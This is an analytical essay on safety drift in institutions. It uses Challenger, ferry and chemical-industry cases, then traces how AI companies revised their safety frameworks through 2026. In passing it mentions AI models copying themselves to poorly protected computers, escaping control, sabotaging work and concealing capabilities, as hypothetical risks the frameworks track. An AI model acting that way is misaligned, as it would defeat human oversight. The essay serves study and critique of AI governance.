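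In 1978 people wanted the largest safety improvements for the hazards they considered riskiest, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. By 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Handguns received the highest risk score, yet on average participants considered that risk about acceptable. These results are harder to explain as learning, because people who had simply learned that some hazards were small should still have wanted to reduce the ones they thought were large. They are weak evidence of drift, however, because an average can combine people who want much stricter gun laws with people who want looser ones.

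Time alone does not make a hazard familiar. By 2013 nuclear power stations had been running for more than half a century, but participants still rated nuclear power the newest and most dreaded of the 30 items.

### Challenger: how damage became normal

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. NASA, the US space agency, had known about damage to O-rings for years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called what had happened the "normalization of deviance", a process in which people gradually come to treat departures from their own standards as normal. In this case it had three stages:

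1. **Anomaly.** Engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, which they had not expected.
2. **Acceptance.** They ran tests, thought they understood the cause and judged the shuttle safe to fly. They also added heat-resistant putty as an extra seal, and the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.
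3. **New baseline.** When erosion happened again, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts that NASA waived its O-ring requirements, which made it acceptable to fly with minimal erosion. Engineers then had a looser standard for judging the next case.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why experienced engineers missed the pattern. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less damage or none, which suggested they had fixed the problem. When the damage was unusually bad, the circumstances seemed too odd to recur. When damage became frequent, the shuttle seemed to be behaving as predicted. Engineers could find a reason to continue after almost any result short of a disaster.

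Schedule pressure also contributed, because NASA had to keep to its schedule to secure its yearly funding from Congress. It declared the shuttle "operational" after four test flights and cut its safety staff even as it flew more often. It stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not delay them to study ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

NASA reviewed each launch at four levels, and nobody hid the erosion. But the reviewers at every level relied on the project engineers' own analysis, so the extra levels added little independent checking. The internal safety office could not run its own tests to challenge that analysis.

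Each flight gave NASA's engineers more data, and they believed they were learning from it. But the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that neither NASA nor its contractor understood why the O-rings were eroding. The flight record was also short. By the rule of three, 24 launches without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one in eight.

The main weakness of this research is that Vaughan started from a disaster. Many shuttle parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, and most of the problems that NASA accepted never destroyed anything. The case shows how drift can happen, but it provides little evidence about how often accepting an anomaly is a mistake.

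The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 makes it less likely that Challenger was a fluke. A piece of insulating foam had struck Columbia during launch, and NASA had accepted such strikes for years. After Challenger, the agency had set up a headquarters safety office, but the safety offices at its centres still got their money from the programmes they oversaw.

### Why work moves towards the limit

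The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen thought such accidents had a common cause. His paper *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes people at work as free to vary what they do within three limits: financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and workers find easier methods to avoid overload. Both tend to bring work closer to the safety limit. A safety campaign can counteract this, but only while it continues.

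People can usually tell when they are short of money or time, but it is much harder to tell when they are near the limit of safety. A well-designed system has several defences, so skipping one normally has no visible effect. Each defence can then decay unnoticed, and whether one person's shortcut is safe depends on which defences other people have already weakened.

Rasmussen used the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, trucks carried excess loads, and the ship sometimes took too many passengers, all of which made it less stable. The company also moved the ship to a port with a different type of berth, and the crew changed the docking procedure under time pressure. Each department was trying to save money or time, and none could see how its choices combined with the others'.

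Rasmussen based the model on accident reports and field studies, and did not measure how often or how quickly work moves towards the limit. The model also has the same weakness as the Challenger research, because investigators seldom write reports on companies that cut their safety margins but stopped before an accident.

Rasmussen accepted much of the objection about learning. He observed that people almost never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants who want to disrupt their office can do so by following every rule. A broken rule is therefore weak evidence of drift by itself. He also thought that working close to a known limit could be safer than keeping an excessive margin, because people under pressure tend to erode such a margin unpredictably.

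On this view, relaxing a precaution is learning rather than drift if people have found out where the limit is. For example, NIH had better information about the limit when it lowered containment for K-12 than when it ended central monitoring.

### Lucky escapes

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended badly but didn't, partly by luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested what people conclude from near misses. They first asked students, and also NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Both groups rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and differently from the one who failed.

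In further experiments, participants made decisions about operating a vehicle whose wheels might be damaged. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but only one group read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

The near-miss group could still have been learning, since a run without a failure is some evidence of safety. Dillon and Tinsley therefore separated the risk people felt from the probability they would calculate. The near-miss group felt safer but had not necessarily lowered its estimate of the chance of failure. Someone who has learned that a hazard is smaller should be able to give a lower estimate, so feeling safer without lowering the estimate is a fairly clear sign of drift.

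The same near miss can be a strong warning or a mild reassurance depending on how the operator records it, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A faulty machine fails in 10 percent of its runs and has a near miss in another 30 percent, while a sound one fails in 1 percent and has a near miss in 3 percent. If the operator records a near miss as a near miss, the chance that the machine is faulty rises from 50 to 91 percent. If the operator records only that the run did not fail, the chance appears to fall slightly, to 48 percent.

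Later experiments narrowed the finding. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people became complacent when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but more careful when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) found that near-losses changed how people traded insurance when they were uncertain what others would do, but not how they valued it individually. So a near miss does not always make people careless, and its effect seems to depend on the setting.

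### Responsible Care

The chemical industry provides evidence about whole companies. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In October 1989 the industry's US trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that required every member to adopt its safety and environmental codes.

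The codes contained over 100 management practices but did not require companies to cut pollution by a set amount. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a member of the association's board called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox compared members with other companies using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and adjusted for each plant's size and type of product. They found that companies that polluted more than others in their part of the industry were more likely to join, and found no evidence that members then improved faster. Lenox went further in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying members had improved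 significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. The trade association replied that it had since replaced the old codes and introduced a security programme with outside verification.

The concern was that joining might let a company relax its efforts, even though nobody had loosened the text of the codes. Membership works a little like insurance, because after an accident a member can point to the programme as proof that it took care, and outsiders may find it hard to tell a careful member from a careless one.

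Dirtier companies were more likely to join, so they might have improved slowly even without the programme. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used statistical methods designed to correct for this, with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, and found a result less favourable to the programme. In several estimates from an earlier draft, members' plants raised their pollution by 7 to 9 percent relative to other plants.

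Accidents are a partial exception. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* suggests that the programme reduced accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. A likely reason is that a serious accident is expensive for the company and hard to hide, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. In 2005, after the period covered by these studies' data, the programme began to require independent certification of every member, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

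This is the best of these bodies of research for distinguishing learning from drift, because the researchers could measure the harm directly and compare members with similar companies outside the programme. If members had relaxed only needless precautions, their emissions should have fallen at least as fast as those of non-members.

### Signs of drift

An outsider with access to an organisation's records could look for the following signs before an accident happens. An organisation that is learning may also show one or two of them, so they justify asking for the evidence behind a change but don't prove that the change was wrong.

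- **A moving baseline:** staff compare a new problem with the last one they accepted, and nobody mentions the original requirement.
- **Repeated waivers:** managers grant the same exception again and again, or rewrite the rule to fit what people already do.
- **Confidence without a number:** people say that an activity has become safer, but nobody has lowered the written estimate of its risk or can name the finding that would justify doing so.
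- **Near misses filed as successes:** reports record that nothing went wrong and leave out how close it came.
- **An early change of label:** managers call something "routine" or "operational" while its behaviour still surprises the people who run it.
- **Less checking of more work:** safety staff, tests or inspections decrease as the activity grows.
- **Dependent reviewers:** the people who check the work get their information or their budget from the people they are checking.
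- **Untested backups:** staff justify skipping one precaution by pointing to another that nobody has tested recently.
- **Progress measured in paperwork:** the organisation counts the policies it has adopted, but not the accidents, leaks or errors they should prevent.
- **Convenient timing:** requests to relax a rule tend to arrive just before a deadline or after a rival's announcement, when no new test results have come in.

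## 2019 to 2024: AI companies write their own safety rules

AI companies began holding back their own work before any of them had a safety framework. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 could continue a passage coherently for a page or more, although a good result usually took a few tries. OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam.

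OpenAI therefore withheld the full model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone with a copy can run and retrain the model, and nobody can recall the copies once they spread. The company published a much smaller version and called the decision an experiment. Nine months later it released the full model.

### GPT-2 and the missing misuse

Between February and November 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, each larger than the last. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, explained that the stages gave it time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the November announcement, reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

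Apart from a few partner organisations, people outside OpenAI had used only the smaller versions of GPT-2, so the record of misuse was weak evidence about the full model, much as a record of contained experiments is weak evidence about uncontained ones. A test by researchers at Cornell University partly addressed this. They asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the full model scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the next largest. OpenAI said the small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. But this compares the new risk with the last one the company had accepted, which is how NASA's engineers came to tolerate O-ring damage. The medium version, released in May, had scored 6.07, so the increase from that version to the full model was more than four times as large.

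It is also unclear how much misuse OpenAI would have noticed. The company monitored forums where people discuss malware, fraud and disinformation, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-2's successor. State-backed groups seldom discuss their operations openly, so OpenAI also consulted professional threat analysts, who saw no change in the groups' activity.

No one could reliably recognise GPT-2's text either. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of it. Suppose that one post in 1,000 on a website is machine-written, and that a detector judges both kinds of post correctly 95 percent of the time. In 100,000 posts, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also about 5,000 genuine ones, so fewer than 2 percent of the flagged posts would be machine-written. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* had estimated in August that a useful detector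 would probably need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate.

OpenAI had said in August that a finding from one of its research partners, or malicious use of the version it was releasing that month, might change its plan. It did not say how bad the finding would have to be. One partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, then showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause, and OpenAI released the full model anyway. The company could reasonably reply that it had assumed from the start that misuse was possible, and that the important question was whether anyone was misusing the model.

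OpenAI had another reason to release GPT-2, whether or not it was safe, because withholding it achieved less as more people became able to replicate it. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Conor Leahy also announced that he had replicated the model and intended to publish his version.

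The release of GPT-2 seems to have done little harm. By 2020 OpenAI had found no successful misuse by the people it was monitoring on the forums, and the threat analysts thought language models might not yet be worth a serious attacker's investment. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". However, OpenAI's assessment depended on GPT-2 being unreliable, and the company warned that much more reliable models could change it. AI companies soon replaced GPT-2 with stronger models, whereas scientists kept using E. coli K-12 for decades after testing it.

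### The first written commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined a year later. They promised, among other things, to red-team their models (have people attack them to find dangers), to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force (White House, *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI*, 2023).

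The first safety frameworks were more specific. Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei had co-written the GPT-2 announcement, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Anthropic (2023) modelled its policy loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set rising degrees of laboratory containment much like P1 to P4. AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) covered models that clearly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its best model, Claude 2, at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any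 ASL-3 model.

### How one threshold worked

A model met Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold for self-copying if it passed at least half of a set of tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One of the five sample tasks was to write a program that would spread an AI agent to poorly protected computers on a test network.

To pass a task, the model had to succeed only once in ten tries. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each try would pass with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Anthropic chose this low threshold because it expected developers could quickly improve a model that succeeded one time in ten.

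Anthropic promised to run the tests every three months and whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods. The company also aimed to set the tests so that a model would trigger them at a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If the danger began at 60 units, for example, a model would trigger the tests at 10. A model that just missed triggering them at 9.9 units would be tested again by 39.6, still well below 60.

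If a model triggered the tests, Anthropic had to have ASL-3 security in place before training it further. With that security, criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and a government could do so only at significant expense. The company also couldn't release an ASL-3 model or use it internally until leading experts had tried and failed to get help from it in causing a catastrophe.

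If the security was not ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. It could resume only once the security was in place, or if it concluded that the test had been too strict and wrote a better one. The second option was the weakest part of the procedure because, although some tests would turn out to be too strict, the company would be judging its own test while an expensive training run stood idle. As a partial safeguard, it had to update the published policy before resuming.

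OpenAI's rule differed by taking safeguards into account. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, persuasion, and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

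Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was looser. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put it on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized the document for often using the word "aim" and never "commit".

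At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. The signatories listed in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) included companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Under the terms described in Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company would say by the next summit, in France in early 2025, which risks it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Because each company chose its own thresholds, it could set them high enough that it would never have to stop.

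### Who could change the rules

The companies expected to revise their frameworks, just as the organisers of Asilomar had expected to revise theirs. Anthropic predicted "rapid iteration and course correction" when it announced its policy. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, called Google DeepMind's version exploratory. But the three original texts set very different conditions for a change:

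| Framework | Who decides | On what grounds | With what notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board | New knowledge about models and safeguards, or an extreme emergency | Publication before the change takes effect |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | The chief executive or a delegate, though the board can reverse the decision | A written case with the evidence for and against | To the board and staff |
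| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Nobody named | Better understanding of risks and benefits | Publication of substantive revisions "as appropriate" |

Anthropic gave the public the firmest promise of notice, but it set no minimum period, so it could have published a change the day before adopting it. NIH's 1978 rules had guaranteed 30 days' notice. OpenAI was the only one of the three to require staff to write down the evidence against a change. Those records would have helped outsiders judge whether evidence had led the company to loosen its rules, but OpenAI promised to show them only to its board and staff.

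Anthropic's emergency provision was an early, narrow competitor clause, which lets a company lower its safeguards if rivals proceed without comparable ones. It applied only if someone such as a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would then have to consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public. Outside such an emergency, the company wrote that it could lower a model's safety level if society's defences improved or dangerous information became widely available. It ruled out doing so because other companies' language models were just as dangerous, an argument that had helped justify the release of GPT-2.

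None of the three companies generally required stronger evidence to loosen a rule than to tighten one. This mattered because the AI companies, unlike NIH in 1976, began with light safeguards and promised to add more as their models became more capable. A company could therefore loosen its framework without removing any existing precaution, by raising a threshold before a model reached it or weakening a promised safeguard before a model required it. All three companies have since revised their frameworks, and Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

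### Whether companies kept their commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. The paper divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for each item if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the item.

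| Company | Items met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon and Meta | 66.7% each |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company could have kept a promise without getting credit for it. This matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was about 17 percent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, which does not fit the individual scores it reports.) Companies have a good reason not to describe their defences in detail, though some published a little. The average of 34.4 percent for encouraging outsiders to report flaws is harder to excuse, because a reward scheme does little if outsiders don't know about it.

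Some of the high scores are also misleading. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92.2 percent, partly because companies without models that generate audio or images got full marks. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but doing so also helps advertise the models.

Two researchers scored each item separately and initially agreed on only about three-quarters of the scores. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to vague commitments such as "advancing privacy". The study also covers a single period, so it cannot show whether companies were becoming more or less careful, or whether they would have taken the same steps without the commitments.

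The companies' own accounts of how they met the Seoul commitments are a weaker substitute for outside scoring. Before the summit in France, OpenAI (2025) published an update describing its internal advisory group and a board committee that oversees major releases, but did not score its own compliance.

Anthropic was more open about its failures. In an October 2024 entry on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) listed several ways it had fallen short of its first framework. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company judged that the risk had been minimal and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility.

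Anthropic then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. That may be true, but a three-day delay hardly required adding three months. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to provide the sixfold safety margin, and that it could not yet predict such margins with confidence. Without a reliable margin, the company could not be sure that testing at every fourfold increase would catch a dangerous model in time.

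## 2025 to 2026: what companies changed in their safety frameworks

The first safety frameworks mostly described what companies would do about models they had not yet built. In 2025 the companies began to build those models, and they kept some of their promises and changed others.

### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

On 31 March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its promise to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. It committed instead to reviewing all its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dangerous abilities do not come grouped in neat levels, so defining a whole level at once would add needless complexity.

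The timing was convenient, because Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May. But the March revision also made some of the changes the company had promised. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and split the threshold for automating AI research into two levels.

On 14 May Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which it called a minor revision. The old standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state, so the company no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model's weights.

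Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a single thief could publish the weights for everyone. If 50 employees could steal them and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so each year, the yearly chance of a theft would be about 5 percent. Anthropic did not cite a test result as a reason for the change. It was also about to need to meet the standard, so pressure may have contributed.

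Later that month the company tightened its precautions by introducing ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic says it took a precautionary approach when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available before such trials ended.

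Anthropic put the safeguards in place despite their drawbacks instead of using that uncertainty as a reason to wait. It has kept the safeguards since.

### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI published its second Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company, which had previously considered releasing only models rated medium risk or lower, would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

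This change was smaller than it sounds. OpenAI could already release a highly capable model if safeguards reduced its risk to medium, because the old ratings counted the effect of safeguards. The new ratings describe what a model can do, and the company then decides whether its safeguards are good enough. However, staff no longer had to rate the model a second time with its safeguards in place. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, praised the clearer structure but objected that the framework did not specify how sure the company had to be that the safeguards worked.

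OpenAI also stopped rating its models on persuasion, one of its four original risk areas. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" in this area. Under the old rules, a rating one level higher would have required OpenAI to add safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion by monitoring use after release and through its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying.

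OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm had to be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits these conditions poorly, since a slow shift in public opinion is hard to measure and hard to attribute to one model. But a risk can be hard to measure and still be severe, and terms of service do little about a model that is itself manipulative. OpenAI did not cite a finding that its models were less persuasive than it had feared.

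Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, based on its own research into how generative AI can manipulate people.

OpenAI's revision also broadened parts of the framework. Axios reported new categories for models that could copy themselves or conceal their capabilities, although these did not have the same standing as the three areas OpenAI still tracked fully. According to the forum post, the revision covered misaligned models inside the company (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) much better than before.

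### Competitor clauses spread

Anthropic's first competitor clause, in 2023, applied only in an extreme emergency. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI, points out that the company widened the clause in October 2024. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to act. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers still thought the promise to pause was unconditional.

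Google DeepMind followed in February 2025. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on what other developers did. Meta published its first framework the same month. Its thresholds applied only to models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, which arguably excluded any model no more capable than a rival's.

OpenAI added its clause in April. By Fortune's account, the company would even consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Under its own conditions, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions would stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful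 company, but how far it could loosen its safeguards would still depend on its least careful rival.

The argument for such clauses is better for misuse than for loss of control. If criminals can already get help with an attack from one company's model, a second model of the same kind may add little danger. But a rival's recklessness does not make a second model less likely to escape its developer's control. If each model has an independent 1 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent.

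### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the second list if its rivals don't.

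| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training or release, unless the competitor clause applied | No general duty to pause |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the industry |
| Lowest threshold for AI research | A model that could do an entry-level researcher's job | Two years of AI progress in one |
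| Sabotage by a model | No separate category | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Assessment of overall risk | Not required | Published every three to six months |

Anthropic did not remove any safeguard it was already using. It loosened only its promises about future models.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade others to act when a model approached one. The US government had come to favour competitiveness over safety rules. The company also might be unable to meet its highest standards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

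In the policy itself, Anthropic put more weight on competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. Anthropic acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The company dropped its pause commitment because of a forecast about its rivals that no finding about its own models' safety could have changed.

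Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

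The second condition is hard to meet. If five rivals were close to building such a model, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of having adequate safeguards, the chance that all five had them would be about 33 percent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each rival, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies.

This change reverses the default when nobody knows what rivals are doing. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and needed a reason to lower them. Now, according to Williams and Freund, the company starts from a lower level and adopts stronger safeguards only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Like Anthropic's old policy, the NIH Guidelines of 1976 required a reason to lower containment.

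### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's defenders argue that the old promise had become harmful because it gave staff a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Such a declaration could force the company to pause or to buy very expensive safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, made the company's case and acknowledged that moving away from the implied promise to pause was the biggest change.

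Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They reasoned that Anthropic had three options if it reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready. It could pause and fall behind, or it could invoke its competitor clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its own model added. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise openly and offer something in return.

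But they also had several concerns. A company that actually paused would credibly signal danger and might push governments to act, while a report admitting high risk would attract much less attention. People who had believed the promise had lost trust in Anthropic. Other companies might cite its decision to justify weakening their own frameworks without offering anything in return. And if the problem was that no company could act alone, Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation.

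The argument from honesty is sound, since a promise nobody expects Anthropic to keep gives false reassurance. But it is a poor defence of the company's earlier conduct, because Anthropic had let people believe in the promise for over two years.

There is now some evidence on whether a frontier company can slow down alone and stay competitive. In November 2026 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks. He said the main reasons were to secure the model's weights and to improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier before using it for research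 on improving later models. It had paused the general release of new advanced models too (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

So a company can slow down on its own, at least for a few weeks. That does not refute the February argument, which was about pauses that might last much longer. The policy did not require any of these steps, and Anthropic can end them without amending it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, said only that the company hoped to formalise them over time.

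### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research four times in 16 months. The threshold reflects a concern that AI might speed up AI development so much that new dangers appear faster than anyone can prepare for them.

In March 2025 Anthropic set the lower of its two levels at a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, the company would have had to publish an "affirmative case", an argument that it had identified and reduced the risks of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6, its newest model, had not crossed this level. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

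Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that level and kept only the higher one. Removing a threshold just as a model approaches it looks like drift. Anthropic partly offset this by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for stronger models when it was unsure about the threshold. In the new policy, Anthropic recommends that the industry make a strong argument for safety at the higher level, but no longer commits to making an affirmative case of its own.

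The next two changes concerned what counts as doubling. In April, version 3.1 specified that the pace of AI progress itself had to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity was not enough. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is 9 times. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably produce much less than that.

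In July, version 3.4 added that the threshold would be crossed only if overall progress was accelerating. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, and the tools kept it at the usual pace. The tools would have doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because a steady trend is not a sign of runaway improvement. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

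Both clarifications are defensible, and the aim is difficult to put into words. But each made the threshold harder to reach than some readers would have expected.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes the filing and notes that a day earlier Anthropic had said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because the expected pace of progress across models can meet the threshold.

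A company that was rewording its threshold to avoid crossing it would be unlikely to have declared it crossed on the basis of a forecast. But the declaration now commits Anthropic to much less. Under the 2025 policy, the company would have had to strengthen its security greatly or stop, unless it used its competitor clause. Under version 3.4, it plans to keep detailed records of its AI development, use AI to search them for threats, pursue ambitious security research and publish its findings. This supports the argument that the old rules discouraged candour, and shows how much the company had given up to remove that discouragement.

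### Reports, goals and outside reviewers

Anthropic offered more information in place of the pause commitment. Its risk reports cover some models that it uses only internally, which the documents accompanying public releases may miss. If the case for continuing depends heavily on comparisons with rivals, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the policy changes since the previous report.

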